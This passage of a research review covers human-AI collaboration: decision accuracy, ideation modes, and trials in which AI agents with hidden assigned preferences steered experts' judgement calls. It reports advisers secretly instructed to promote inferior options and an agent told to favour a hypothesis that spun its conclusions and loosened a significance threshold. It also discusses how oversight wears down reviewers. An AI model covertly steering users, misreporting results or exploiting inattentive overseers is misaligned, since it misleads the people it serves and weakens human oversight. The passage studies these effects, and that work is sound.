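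The update's agents may also have missed studies or misread them. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers that it rechecked. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. That is reassuring, but with a sample this small, the agents could still have made such errors in nearly 10% of all papers. The researchers also did small checks of their own, which they call a sanity check.

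The update also includes only peer-reviewed experiments. Because peer review takes time, many must have used models well behind those available in late 2026. A newer model would score higher on its own, but people and AI together would improve as much only if people accepted enough of its advice.

### What each view can take from the figures

If a person is going to make the decision anyway, AI advice will usually improve it. The size of the improvement is less certain, because smaller experiments reported larger effects in both meta-analyses, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The figures do not support the claim that involving a person usually makes an AI more accurate.

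A reviewer of the earlier paper made a better argument for keeping people involved. The reviewer wrote that organisations insist on human supervision because they worry about rare, serious errors, which an average does not capture. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and makes 50 minor errors that cost 1 unit each and two serious ones that cost 100 each, totalling 250. If adding a supervisor changes this to 70 minor errors and one serious one, the total falls to 170. Accuracy also falls, from 94.8% to 92.9%, but the supervisor is worth having if she costs less than the 80 units saved.

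Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the objection and recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are. Supervision could therefore be worthwhile, but researchers still have to show that supervisors catch the serious errors, and an experiment with 30 cases per person will rarely include an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

Advocates of automation can cite the loss of 0.54 where the AI was better, and a test with a newer model also supports their case. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a contest to forecast how much money 30 Kickstarter ventures would raise. The forecasts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and adding their forecasts to the AI's reduced accuracy. Berger and colleagues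 note that combining independent judgements statistically often produces synergy, as it would have with the radiologists. But the method has to give the weaker forecaster little enough weight, and in some cases the best weight may be close to zero.

These results do not justify automating every task where AI does better on average. The researchers compared performance only on what they measured, and the AI may still do worse on an identifiable group of cases, as it did with the woodpeckers. Where people alone outperform AI alone, the earlier figures support giving them AI advice rather than letting the AI decide, which also fits the formula for choosing between automation and advice.

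Both meta-analyses give some support to the view that organisations should divide the work between people and AI, but little of this evidence shows cause and effect. The earlier meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for therapists alone. In another, a model learned to pass some images on to people. This raised accuracy to 84%, from 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

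In the third experiment, people edited AI-drafted summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, higher than summaries by the AI alone (4.7) but lower than summaries by people alone (5.8).

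## Producing ideas: should the person or the AI lead?

A person can share creative work with an AI by editing its draft, giving it a rough idea to expand, or doing all the writing while it asks questions. These arrangements differ in who leads, meaning who supplies most of the content. The pooled results for creation tasks do not separate these arrangements, so they give little help in choosing between them.

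Producing ideas also differs from deciding a case, such as whether an X-ray shows a finding, because many different answers can be acceptable. A company that wants a new product usually collects several ideas and develops the best, so the value of each idea depends on the others in the pool. A second proposal for a folding bicycle lock adds little, however well its author describes it. Researchers therefore measure the variety of the pool as well as the quality of each idea.

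A simple model shows how the two trade off. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and someone picks the most promising of n independent ideas. The expected value of that idea is

μ + r × σ × e(n),

where r is the correlation between how good ideas look and how good they turn out to be. The term e(n) is the expected height of the best of n ideas above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100.

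Variety is worth more to an organisation that can tell which ideas are good. Suppose an AI raises average quality by 0.5σ but makes people's ideas so alike that 100 of them amount to only 10 different ones. If the company can always recognise the best idea, the lost variety lowers the quality of its chosen idea by 0.97σ, which outweighs the 0.5σ gain. If r is only 0.3, the loss is 0.29σ, and the AI's help is worth having.

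### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested several ways of dividing the lead between a person and an AI. They asked 486 people in the UK to find a new use for something cars already have, such as cameras, speakers or steering wheels. They randomly assigned them to five groups, four of which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

In the model-led group, participants typed an idea of at most ten words. The AI rewrote it to make it more original and useful, and participants could edit the new version before submitting it.

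Participants in the suggestion group also began with their own idea. The AI showed them three alternatives, and they revised their idea in a text box. The AI then offered three ways to develop the idea, and they revised it again.

In the question group, the chatbot responded to the first idea with facts about the car's hardware and analogies from other fields, which led to three alternative ideas. (The paper is unclear on whether the AI or the participant wrote them.) Participants chose one alternative and developed it by answering the chatbot's questions. A fourth group had an ordinary chat window with no special instructions, and the fifth had no AI.

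Everyone could change the final text, so a person made the final decision in every group. But the model-led mode works like a human-in-the-loop system, while the suggestion and question modes are closer to AI-in-the-loop.

Four people with experience in a car maker's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. To measure variety, the researchers used a language model to convert each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated

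diversity = 1 − cosine similarity (the idea, the average of the group's other ideas).

An idea that closely resembles the rest scores near 0. Participants also rated how far the idea felt like their own and how much mental effort the task took. The averages were:

| Group | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
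| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Idea quality was 0.55 standard deviations higher than with no AI when the AI rewrote the idea, and 0.36 higher when it asked questions. Suggestions and ordinary chat made no significant difference. Asking questions led to more diverse ideas than rewriting (d = 0.76, where d is Hedges' g without the small-sample correction) and a stronger sense of ownership (d = 0.57). The planned tests did not directly compare idea quality between these two modes, and with about 100 people in each group, the 0.15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

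Question mode took more effort than rewriting, and about as much as working without AI. It led to more variety and a stronger sense of ownership than rewriting did, but its users still felt less ownership than people who had no AI.

Maier and colleagues also read a random sample of 20 conversations from each of several groups. In the model-led group, 18 of the 20 participants simply accepted the rewrite. In the suggestion group, 5 added nothing of their own and 11 added only minor details. All 20 people in the question group developed their ideas substantially, and 8 of them added something new. One had proposed using a car's cameras for video calls. After the chatbot mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

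The researchers also compared each participant's final idea with their first. Rewriting moved people's ideas towards the average of the group's first ideas (a change of −0.09), and question mode moved them away from it (+0.07). This is better evidence than the group averages alone because it accounts for where each person started.

However, a pool of ideas can score high on diversity without being useful. Ordinary chat scored as well as question mode on diversity, but its ideas were no better than those of unaided people. Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the chat ideas ignored the limits of the task. The experiment also cannot show which part of question mode helped, because that mode combined facts, analogies, a choice of alternatives and questions.

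### A second experiment with product ideas

Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with 640 people, who had to invent a product under £40 for university students. This time everyone's first idea could be up to 15 words long. The researchers added a second model-led group, in which the AI improved the idea over several steps and participants chose among its proposals. Students rated the results.

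Questions and a single rewrite improved quality by almost the same amount compared with no AI (d = 0.49 and 0.50), while suggestions again did not improve it. Questions again produced more variety than a single rewrite, though by a smaller margin (d = 0.39). Suggestions produced even more variety (d = 1.04 compared with the single rewrite), after showing no significant advantage in the first experiment. Whether questions or suggestions produce the more varied pool therefore seems to depend on the task.

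In the new group, where the AI led over several steps, users' ideas were about as diverse as the question group's, so a model can take the lead without making everyone's ideas alike. But these users felt much less ownership than the question group (d = 1.33), a larger gap than the one between the question group and the single-rewrite group (d = 0.49).

Students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Ideas from question mode averaged 2.51 and those from the stepwise model-led mode 2.50, compared with 2.34 for ideas from people without AI. Ideas that the AI had rewritten once averaged only 2.24, despite being rated high in quality. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that polished ideas may not be marketable.

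### Better ideas that resemble each other

Researchers had seen the trade-off between quality and variety before. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, GPT-4 helped people write more creative short stories but made the stories more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies, including that experiment. People with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86, −1.33 to −0.40).

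The estimate for diversity comes from just six experiments in four studies, though it stayed clearly negative whichever one the researchers left out. The estimate for creativity became statistically insignificant when they left out certain studies. Laypeople seemed to benefit from AI, while participants with academic or business backgrounds did not.

Professionals did benefit in a large field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household and personal-care goods. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Organization Science*, June 2026) describes how 791 employees spent a day working on real problems from their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, each with one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Half of the conditions included a tool built on GPT-4.

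Expert judges rated the solutions without knowing who had worked in pairs or used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, quality was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI, 0.37 higher for individuals with AI and 0.39 higher for pairs with AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

The very best solutions followed a different pattern. About 15% of the solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% from individuals without AI. For individuals with AI, the share was about 8%, which was not significantly higher than for individuals without it. Pairs with AI were not significantly ahead of pairs without it either. A company that wants an outstanding product may still benefit from having two people work together.

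Participants first wrote five ideas, then chose one and developed it, so the researchers could see at which stages AI helped. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas. But participants with AI picked their own best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for random choice. The ideas they picked were still better on average, because they were choosing from better ones. In the formula, μ rose enough to make up for a lower r.

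*The Cybernetic Teammate* offers two possible reasons for the poorer choices. Chatbots tend to praise a user's ideas, which could make people less critical. People may also understand an idea less well if the AI did much of the thinking, and many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final text. The experiment tested neither explanation.

The paper also argues that AI did not make the results more uniform, because the gap in quality between a participant's best and worst ideas stayed the same. That is a different kind of variety from the one Maier and colleagues measured, since two employees can each produce a strong idea and a weak one while proposing the same products. Another result from the experiment suggests some convergence. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this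 difference disappeared. Each proposal may have been more balanced, but a manager who consulted both departments would have seen less contrast between their proposals.

### Research ideas after someone has carried them out

When experts rate a research idea that nobody has tried, they have to guess whether it will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas by having researchers carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The new study randomly assigned one of these ideas to each of 43 researchers, without telling them whether a person or an AI had produced it. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea, and other experts then reviewed the finished papers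 and code.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference was not significant, so the clearest result is that their apparent lead disappeared.

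Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the methods would work, and once they saw results they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small improvements. Some of the AI's proposals also included impressive studies with human participants that the researchers could not afford to run, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions. For most measures, even experts' scores for the proposals were only weakly correlated with scores for the finished projects, so picking the most exciting proposal from a long list would not have helped much.

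All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and the AI was a 2024 model. Newer systems can test their own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed improvements to AI training, and software turned the proposals into code and ran it. In each round, the model combined successful ideas from earlier rounds and proposed others that were deliberately different. Within ten rounds, it raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best entry from a Stanford graduate class (68.8%). On a second task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

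The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for ideas that worked. The average idea improved but the best did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. As in the bicycle lock example, a higher average can come with too little variety to produce a better best idea.

By August 2026, AI agents were competing with experienced researchers. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers for correcting faults in small language models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. For each of the seven faults they addressed, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

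Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise about 150 methods while the researchers could not revise theirs. In a second test, which is more relevant to who should lead, agents that began with a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, over 30 runs of each kind. People still chose the faults and the tests, and without those tests the agents would have had no measure of improvement.

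The agents' methods were often alike. Of those meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% used the same basic approach. Agents that explored more widely did not score higher, perhaps because repeated testing let agents refine a good approach instead of finding a new one. When the researchers made two agents discard methods that an AI judge rated too familiar, the winning methods were more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the main tests. In a broader check of the corrected models' behaviour, one of these methods did much better than the ordinary ones and the other did worse.

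Not every field has quick, reliable tests. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated economics research with human work and attributes more of the difference in quality to weaker ideas than to execution, which accounts for only 29%.

### Letting the AI generate and people choose

The results for research agents support going further and having an AI produce all the ideas while people only choose among them. An AI can produce hundreds of ideas for little money. Holzner and colleagues found no significant difference in creativity between people and AI working separately (g = −0.05), and correcting for possible unpublished studies moved the estimate to 0.36 in the AI's favour. They also cite research in which human involvement did not significantly improve AI-generated ideas. If 18 out of 20 people accept a rewrite unchanged, they mainly contribute the few words they typed at the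 start.

Many experiments have also limited the AI to a single answer. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), two AIs criticised and refined each other's ideas and did better than pairs of people. The paper reports that human-AI pairs in earlier work often failed to improve because people trusted the AI too readily or did too little to refine the ideas.

The main objection is lack of variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed ideas from four studies and found that those from the AI conditions were less diverse in all 32 comparisons. Giving AI agents different material to read may not be enough to fix this. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), when researchers assigned agents a topic or direction, most models cited a wider range of work than the human research community did, but no population of agents matched the diversity of that community's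 ideas.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) found that mixed groups of people and AIs did better at a word-guessing game than groups of only people or only AIs. Combining different AI systems gave only some of this benefit. The result may not carry over to inventing products, because a word-guessing game has a correct answer.

The other difficulty is choosing among the ideas. If people choose from descriptions alone, r may be too low for a large pool to be much use. Having another AI choose could introduce a bias. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), people rated research proposals from human-AI teams no higher than proposals from human teams, but an AI judge favoured those written with AI help. Letting the AI generate ideas alone therefore makes most sense where someone can test many of them with little effort, as with computer code.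 Where a test takes 100 hours of an expert's time, a shorter list of more varied ideas is likely to be more useful.

### What the idea is for

Someone who needs one decent idea soon, such as a name for a staff event, can let the AI lead. A single rewrite received the highest or nearly the highest quality ratings in both experiments by Maier and colleagues, and it required the least effort in the first. It hardly matters to this person that strangers are getting similar ideas from the same model.

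When a company asks 200 employees for ideas, each employee may do best by accepting an AI's rewrite, which is easy and well rated, but the company then receives many versions of the same few proposals. It would do better to have employees write down a first idea alone and then develop it by answering the AI's questions. It could also add ideas from several different AI systems, as long as someone checks how much they overlap. If it simply told everyone to "use AI", the results might be closer to those of the ordinary chat group, whose ideas were varied but no better than those of people without AI.

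The third case is an idea that its author will have to carry out. Maier and colleagues argue that a sense of ownership can give people the motivation they need to put an idea into practice, which would favour question mode. This is plausible, but they did not check whether participants acted on the ideas. The study of 43 research projects doesn't settle the question either, because everyone in it worked on an idea from another person or an AI. The human ideas' scores held up better even though the people who came up with them were not there to champion them.

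A direct test would have some teams develop a project through questions and give others an AI's rewrite of their first thought, then compare how many teams finished and how well they did. Ownership could also do harm by making people persist with a project despite poor results. If one department proposes ideas and another carries them out, the proposer's sense of ownership may not help much, so the company could put more weight on the quality and variety of ideas.

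## Do people who make the final call really decide?

In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person has the final say, and the case for such systems assumes that the person's judgement shapes the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual picture of an expert working with an AI agent, in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure, how to interpret ambiguous evidence and what to do next. These decisions are often judgement calls, where the evidence supports more than one defensible answer. If the AI settles them in practice, the person's authority may be only formal.

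### Agents with randomly assigned preferences

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board had set a threshold of a 3–4% gain in productivity, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026).

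In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst had to make four decisions before reaching a recommendation. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in productivity levels or by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in farms that joined with the change in farms that did not. They also had to choose which farms to assess and how to weight the data.

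A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the recommendation itself. The participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, says that a hidden prompt told the agent to promote its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that option.

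The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rates as 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms.

If the analysts had ignored the agent, they would still have matched its preference about half the time. The size of its influence is therefore the difference it made to switch the agent from one option to the other:

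effect = 0.86 − (1 − 0.86) = 0.72.

This matches the trial's main estimate of 72 percentage points. As long as nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

Some analysts had expressed a preference before the agent made its case. They changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. IT之家 reports that research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

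The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The main estimate of this effect was 17 points and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). By this stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, but the agent had already affected that estimate through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

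### Why accuracy cannot measure deference here

Researchers can only measure over-reliance when they know the right answer. In this trial both options were defensible, so an analyst could follow the agent every time and still produce competent work, and an accuracy score would not reveal it. The coin flip solves this problem because it cannot depend on the data or on the analyst's existing beliefs. If choices follow the coin, the agent must have influenced them. However, this method does not measure whether the influence did any harm.

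A further 11 analysts chose to work without an AI agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The median time was also longer without an agent, at 90 minutes compared with 65. Mediafax notes that the two groups are not comparable, because those who worked without AI had less experience on average. Still, an agent may well improve the checkable parts of an analysis while also determining the parts that nobody can check.

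The analysts' own accounts did not reveal this influence. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% ever mentioned the agent, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people justifying a method normally give their reasons without saying where they got them. But Obozrevatel adds that the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who credited the agent. Analysts' sense of ownership is therefore not evidence that they made the decision.

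Usage data have a similar limitation. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to see how people use the agent. If an analyst tells the agent to use difference-in-differences, a count of instructions will record the decision as hers, even if the agent had just persuaded her to make it.

### Persuasion and surrender

People can follow a sound argument without giving up their independence, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, points out. The agents argued honestly for respectable methods, and an analyst who measures yield per hectare after hearing a good reason to do so is acting reasonably. Other analysts may not have minded which method was used. If two methods are equally good, there is little point in arguing with the agent that is about to write the code.

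Neither explanation is fully reassuring. Analysts tended to choose whichever option the agent argued for, so their choices depended more on which case they heard than on which case was stronger. An analyst who had also worked out the best case for the alternative should have been less affected by the coin flip. Indifference also doesn't easily explain why analysts who had already stated a preference abandoned it 60% of the time, though some of those preferences were probably weak.

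Herdağdelen and colleagues do not establish whether the agents persuaded analysts or analysts just went along with them. A further experiment could have some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts followed these agents nearly as often as the ones that gave reasons, the arguments cannot have mattered much. Researchers could also ask analysts to argue for the option they rejected, which should be easier for someone who had weighed both sides.

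Experts do not defer to every kind of AI. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's probabilities too little weight. The analysts may have deferred more because they worked for an hour with an agent that gave reasons and did much of the work, while the radiologists saw only a number. The trial's instructions also gave the agents stronger preferences than they might have in ordinary use, and according to Obozrevatel, the researchers cautioned that everyday influence could be weaker.

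Ordinary use could be worse in another respect. The coin flips spread the agents' preferences evenly between the options, but a commercial model may favour the same option for every user. Suppose ten research teams would split evenly between two methods on their own. If they all used a model that favours the first method, and followed it as often as these analysts did, eight or nine would choose that method. Readers of their papers would see what looks like independent agreement. The researchers warn of this "false consensus", according to IT之家, and are particularly concerned about research on AI safety, where the model under study may also be helping with the analysis.

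### When the advice is bad

An AI adviser's influence matters more when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones, which participants rated before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and this made the odds of participants preferring that option roughly five to eight times higher. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that an adviser has the right goal.

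The person in charge may also decline to decide, for instance by asking for another test or admitting that they do not know. Valerio Capraro, Walter Quattrociocchi and Chiara Marcoccia studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, released in July 2026. According to IBM Think, IBM's news site, the researchers asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked these questions because the AI model nearly always got them wrong. Participants could answer or decline.

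People without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people who could consult it answered 9.2% correctly. Those with access to AI were also much less willing to admit that they did not know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. In a replication, the shares were 3% and 44%. Capraro reports that people with AI were 2.5 times as confident in their answers, while TecnoAndroid reports that confidence nearly doubled.

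In three of the experiments, the researchers paid people for correct answers, penalised wrong ones and gave nothing for declining to answer. If the penalty equals the reward, people should expect to gain from answering only when they are more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who is right 9.2% of the time would lose an average of 0.82 times the reward per question, and would do better to decline every time. The payments made participants more accurate and less inclined to seek or follow the AI's advice, but those with AI were still far less likely to decline than those without it.

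The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy is close to a worst case and does not show how much harm AI advice does in general. An AI that was usually right would have raised accuracy on the same kind of question. The change in people's willingness to decline to answer may be more widely relevant. Capraro and colleagues suggest that people need less confidence to commit to an answer when one is available, though the experiments did not establish this. Participants also declined less often when the AI's answer appeared unasked. In a workplace where software suggests an answer to every case, people could say "we don't know yet" less often even if they have learned nothing new.

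### When experts overrule the AI

Experts can change an AI's output for reasons unrelated to its quality, so frequent changes don't necessarily show that they are using their own judgement. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Two groups of education experts reviewed identical recommended grades for the same student work. The researchers told one group that the recommendations came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader.

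When a recommended grade was harsher than the one an expert would have given, the expert raised it more if it was labeled "AI". The experts seem to have felt freer to overrule a machine than a colleague. Parker reports that an "equity gap" was 22% larger with the AI label, but defines this gap in more than one way, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

This is nearly the opposite of what the analysts did. The grades deserved the same correction whoever had produced them, so the difference is not good evidence of healthy scepticism. The experts either corrected the human grader too little or the AI too much. An organisation that counts overrides to check that its reviewers are paying attention could not tell which. Parker suggests hiding the source of the recommendation until the reviewer has graded the work. That would remove the effect of the label, but it would not help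 reviewers who know that all their recommendations come from an AI.

### Could an AI make these calls alone?

The usual argument for automation is that whoever is more accurate should decide. On a true judgement call, neither answer is more accurate than the other. The argument therefore does not settle whether an AI could decide alone, even if a coin flip can determine what the expert chooses and the expert seems to contribute little. Who should decide then depends on whose assumptions and priorities should count. An AI can pick an option, but its pick may depend on how someone has instructed it.

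*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told agents to look among defensible methods for the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The instruction hardly changed the distribution of one agent's estimates, but that agent's written conclusions nearly always supported the hypothesis. In one run, the agent loosened the usual threshold for significance to include a result with p = 0.10. Someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the instruction had failed.

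People can be influenced in the same way. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites a study in which researchers for and against immigration analysed the same survey data. When many methods are defensible, prior beliefs can affect which ones researchers try and which result they report. Agents let researchers try many methods with little time or effort, which also makes it easier to report only the convenient result.

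The same speed could help people see which of their choices matter. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis, and an agent could run them all. If the estimated gain is above the board's threshold in every version, the choice of method does not affect the recommendation. If it is above in nine and below in seven, the policy depends on the choice of method, and the board should know that. The analysts would need to fix the list of versions before seeing any results, so that they can't drop inconvenient ones.

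Some judgement calls eventually prove right or wrong, and AI can do very well on these. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. Choosing the next experiment takes judgement, but the results soon show whether the choice was good, and the model can use them to make its next choice.

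AI did worse at judging research proposals before anyone had carried them out. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this model may have been little better than chance. Newer models did not improve on that result when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

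*TASTE* compared models' judgements with expert opinion, but experts are not very good at predicting which proposals will work, as Si and colleagues found when they had researchers carry out 43 proposals. A low score therefore shows that models judge proposals differently from experts, but not necessarily worse. Until someone carries out the proposals, an organisation has little evidence for trusting an AI to choose between them. It could reasonably let an AI choose the next experiment, though, in a project that people have already decided to pursue.

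### Asking first and arguing both sides

One common remedy is to keep decisions visible. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) recommends that agents explain the alternatives and run checks. Any change with important consequences should remain a visible decision that the user approves and can reverse. This would prevent an agent from quietly changing the data, but it would not have helped much in the farming trial, where the analysts made the decisions openly and could recall most of them later.

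Moving approval to a higher level has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it begins, instead of asking for approval of each action. Fewer interruptions should leave the user more attention for the strategy. But a plan to "compare yields per hectare" already contains a judgement call, and the user may not notice that there was an alternative.

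Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents either present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view before giving their own, according to IT之家. In the trial, the agent's influence was about 53 points among analysts who had stated a preference, compared with 72 across all analytical decisions. Forming a view first may help, but most of the effect remained. The analysts who stated a preference may also have differed from the rest, since they were not randomly assigned to state one. The heart-sound trial in the next section tests a cognitive forcing design of this kind.

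Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether reading arguments for both sides makes people more accurate on questions with known answers. The 192 participants recruited online could not answer the specialised questions with confidence, but could discuss each one with a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. As in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, a small loss of accuracy on the questions the model gets right can cancel a larger gain on those it gets wrong if the model is right often enough.

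That drawback may not matter for judgement calls, which have no correct answer to talk people out of. The arguments would succeed if analysts' choices no longer followed the coin. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by running the farming trial again with an agent that argues both sides, or with one like Miller's evaluative AI, which offers evidence without recommending anything.

Telling people to check the AI's answer may not be enough. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that people had probably helped because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

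### Loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires knowledge of the task and sustained attention. But supervisors get less practice at the task, and approving one request after another is tedious, so they stop reading what they approve. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this the irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases it cannot handle. Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never acquire the skills to spot a mistake.

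The decline could also affect the AI. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that someone has to follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They also cite self-reports from developers and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The self-reports and the study are fairly thin evidence, because people who complain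 about tedious approvals may still catch the serious errors, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone supervises an agent.

The farming trial suggests that loss of skill is only part of the problem. The trial took participants about an hour, too short for their skills to decay, and experience did not reliably protect them from deferring to the agent. Preserving expertise may be necessary for good oversight, but experts with their skills intact still let the agent settle most of the choices.

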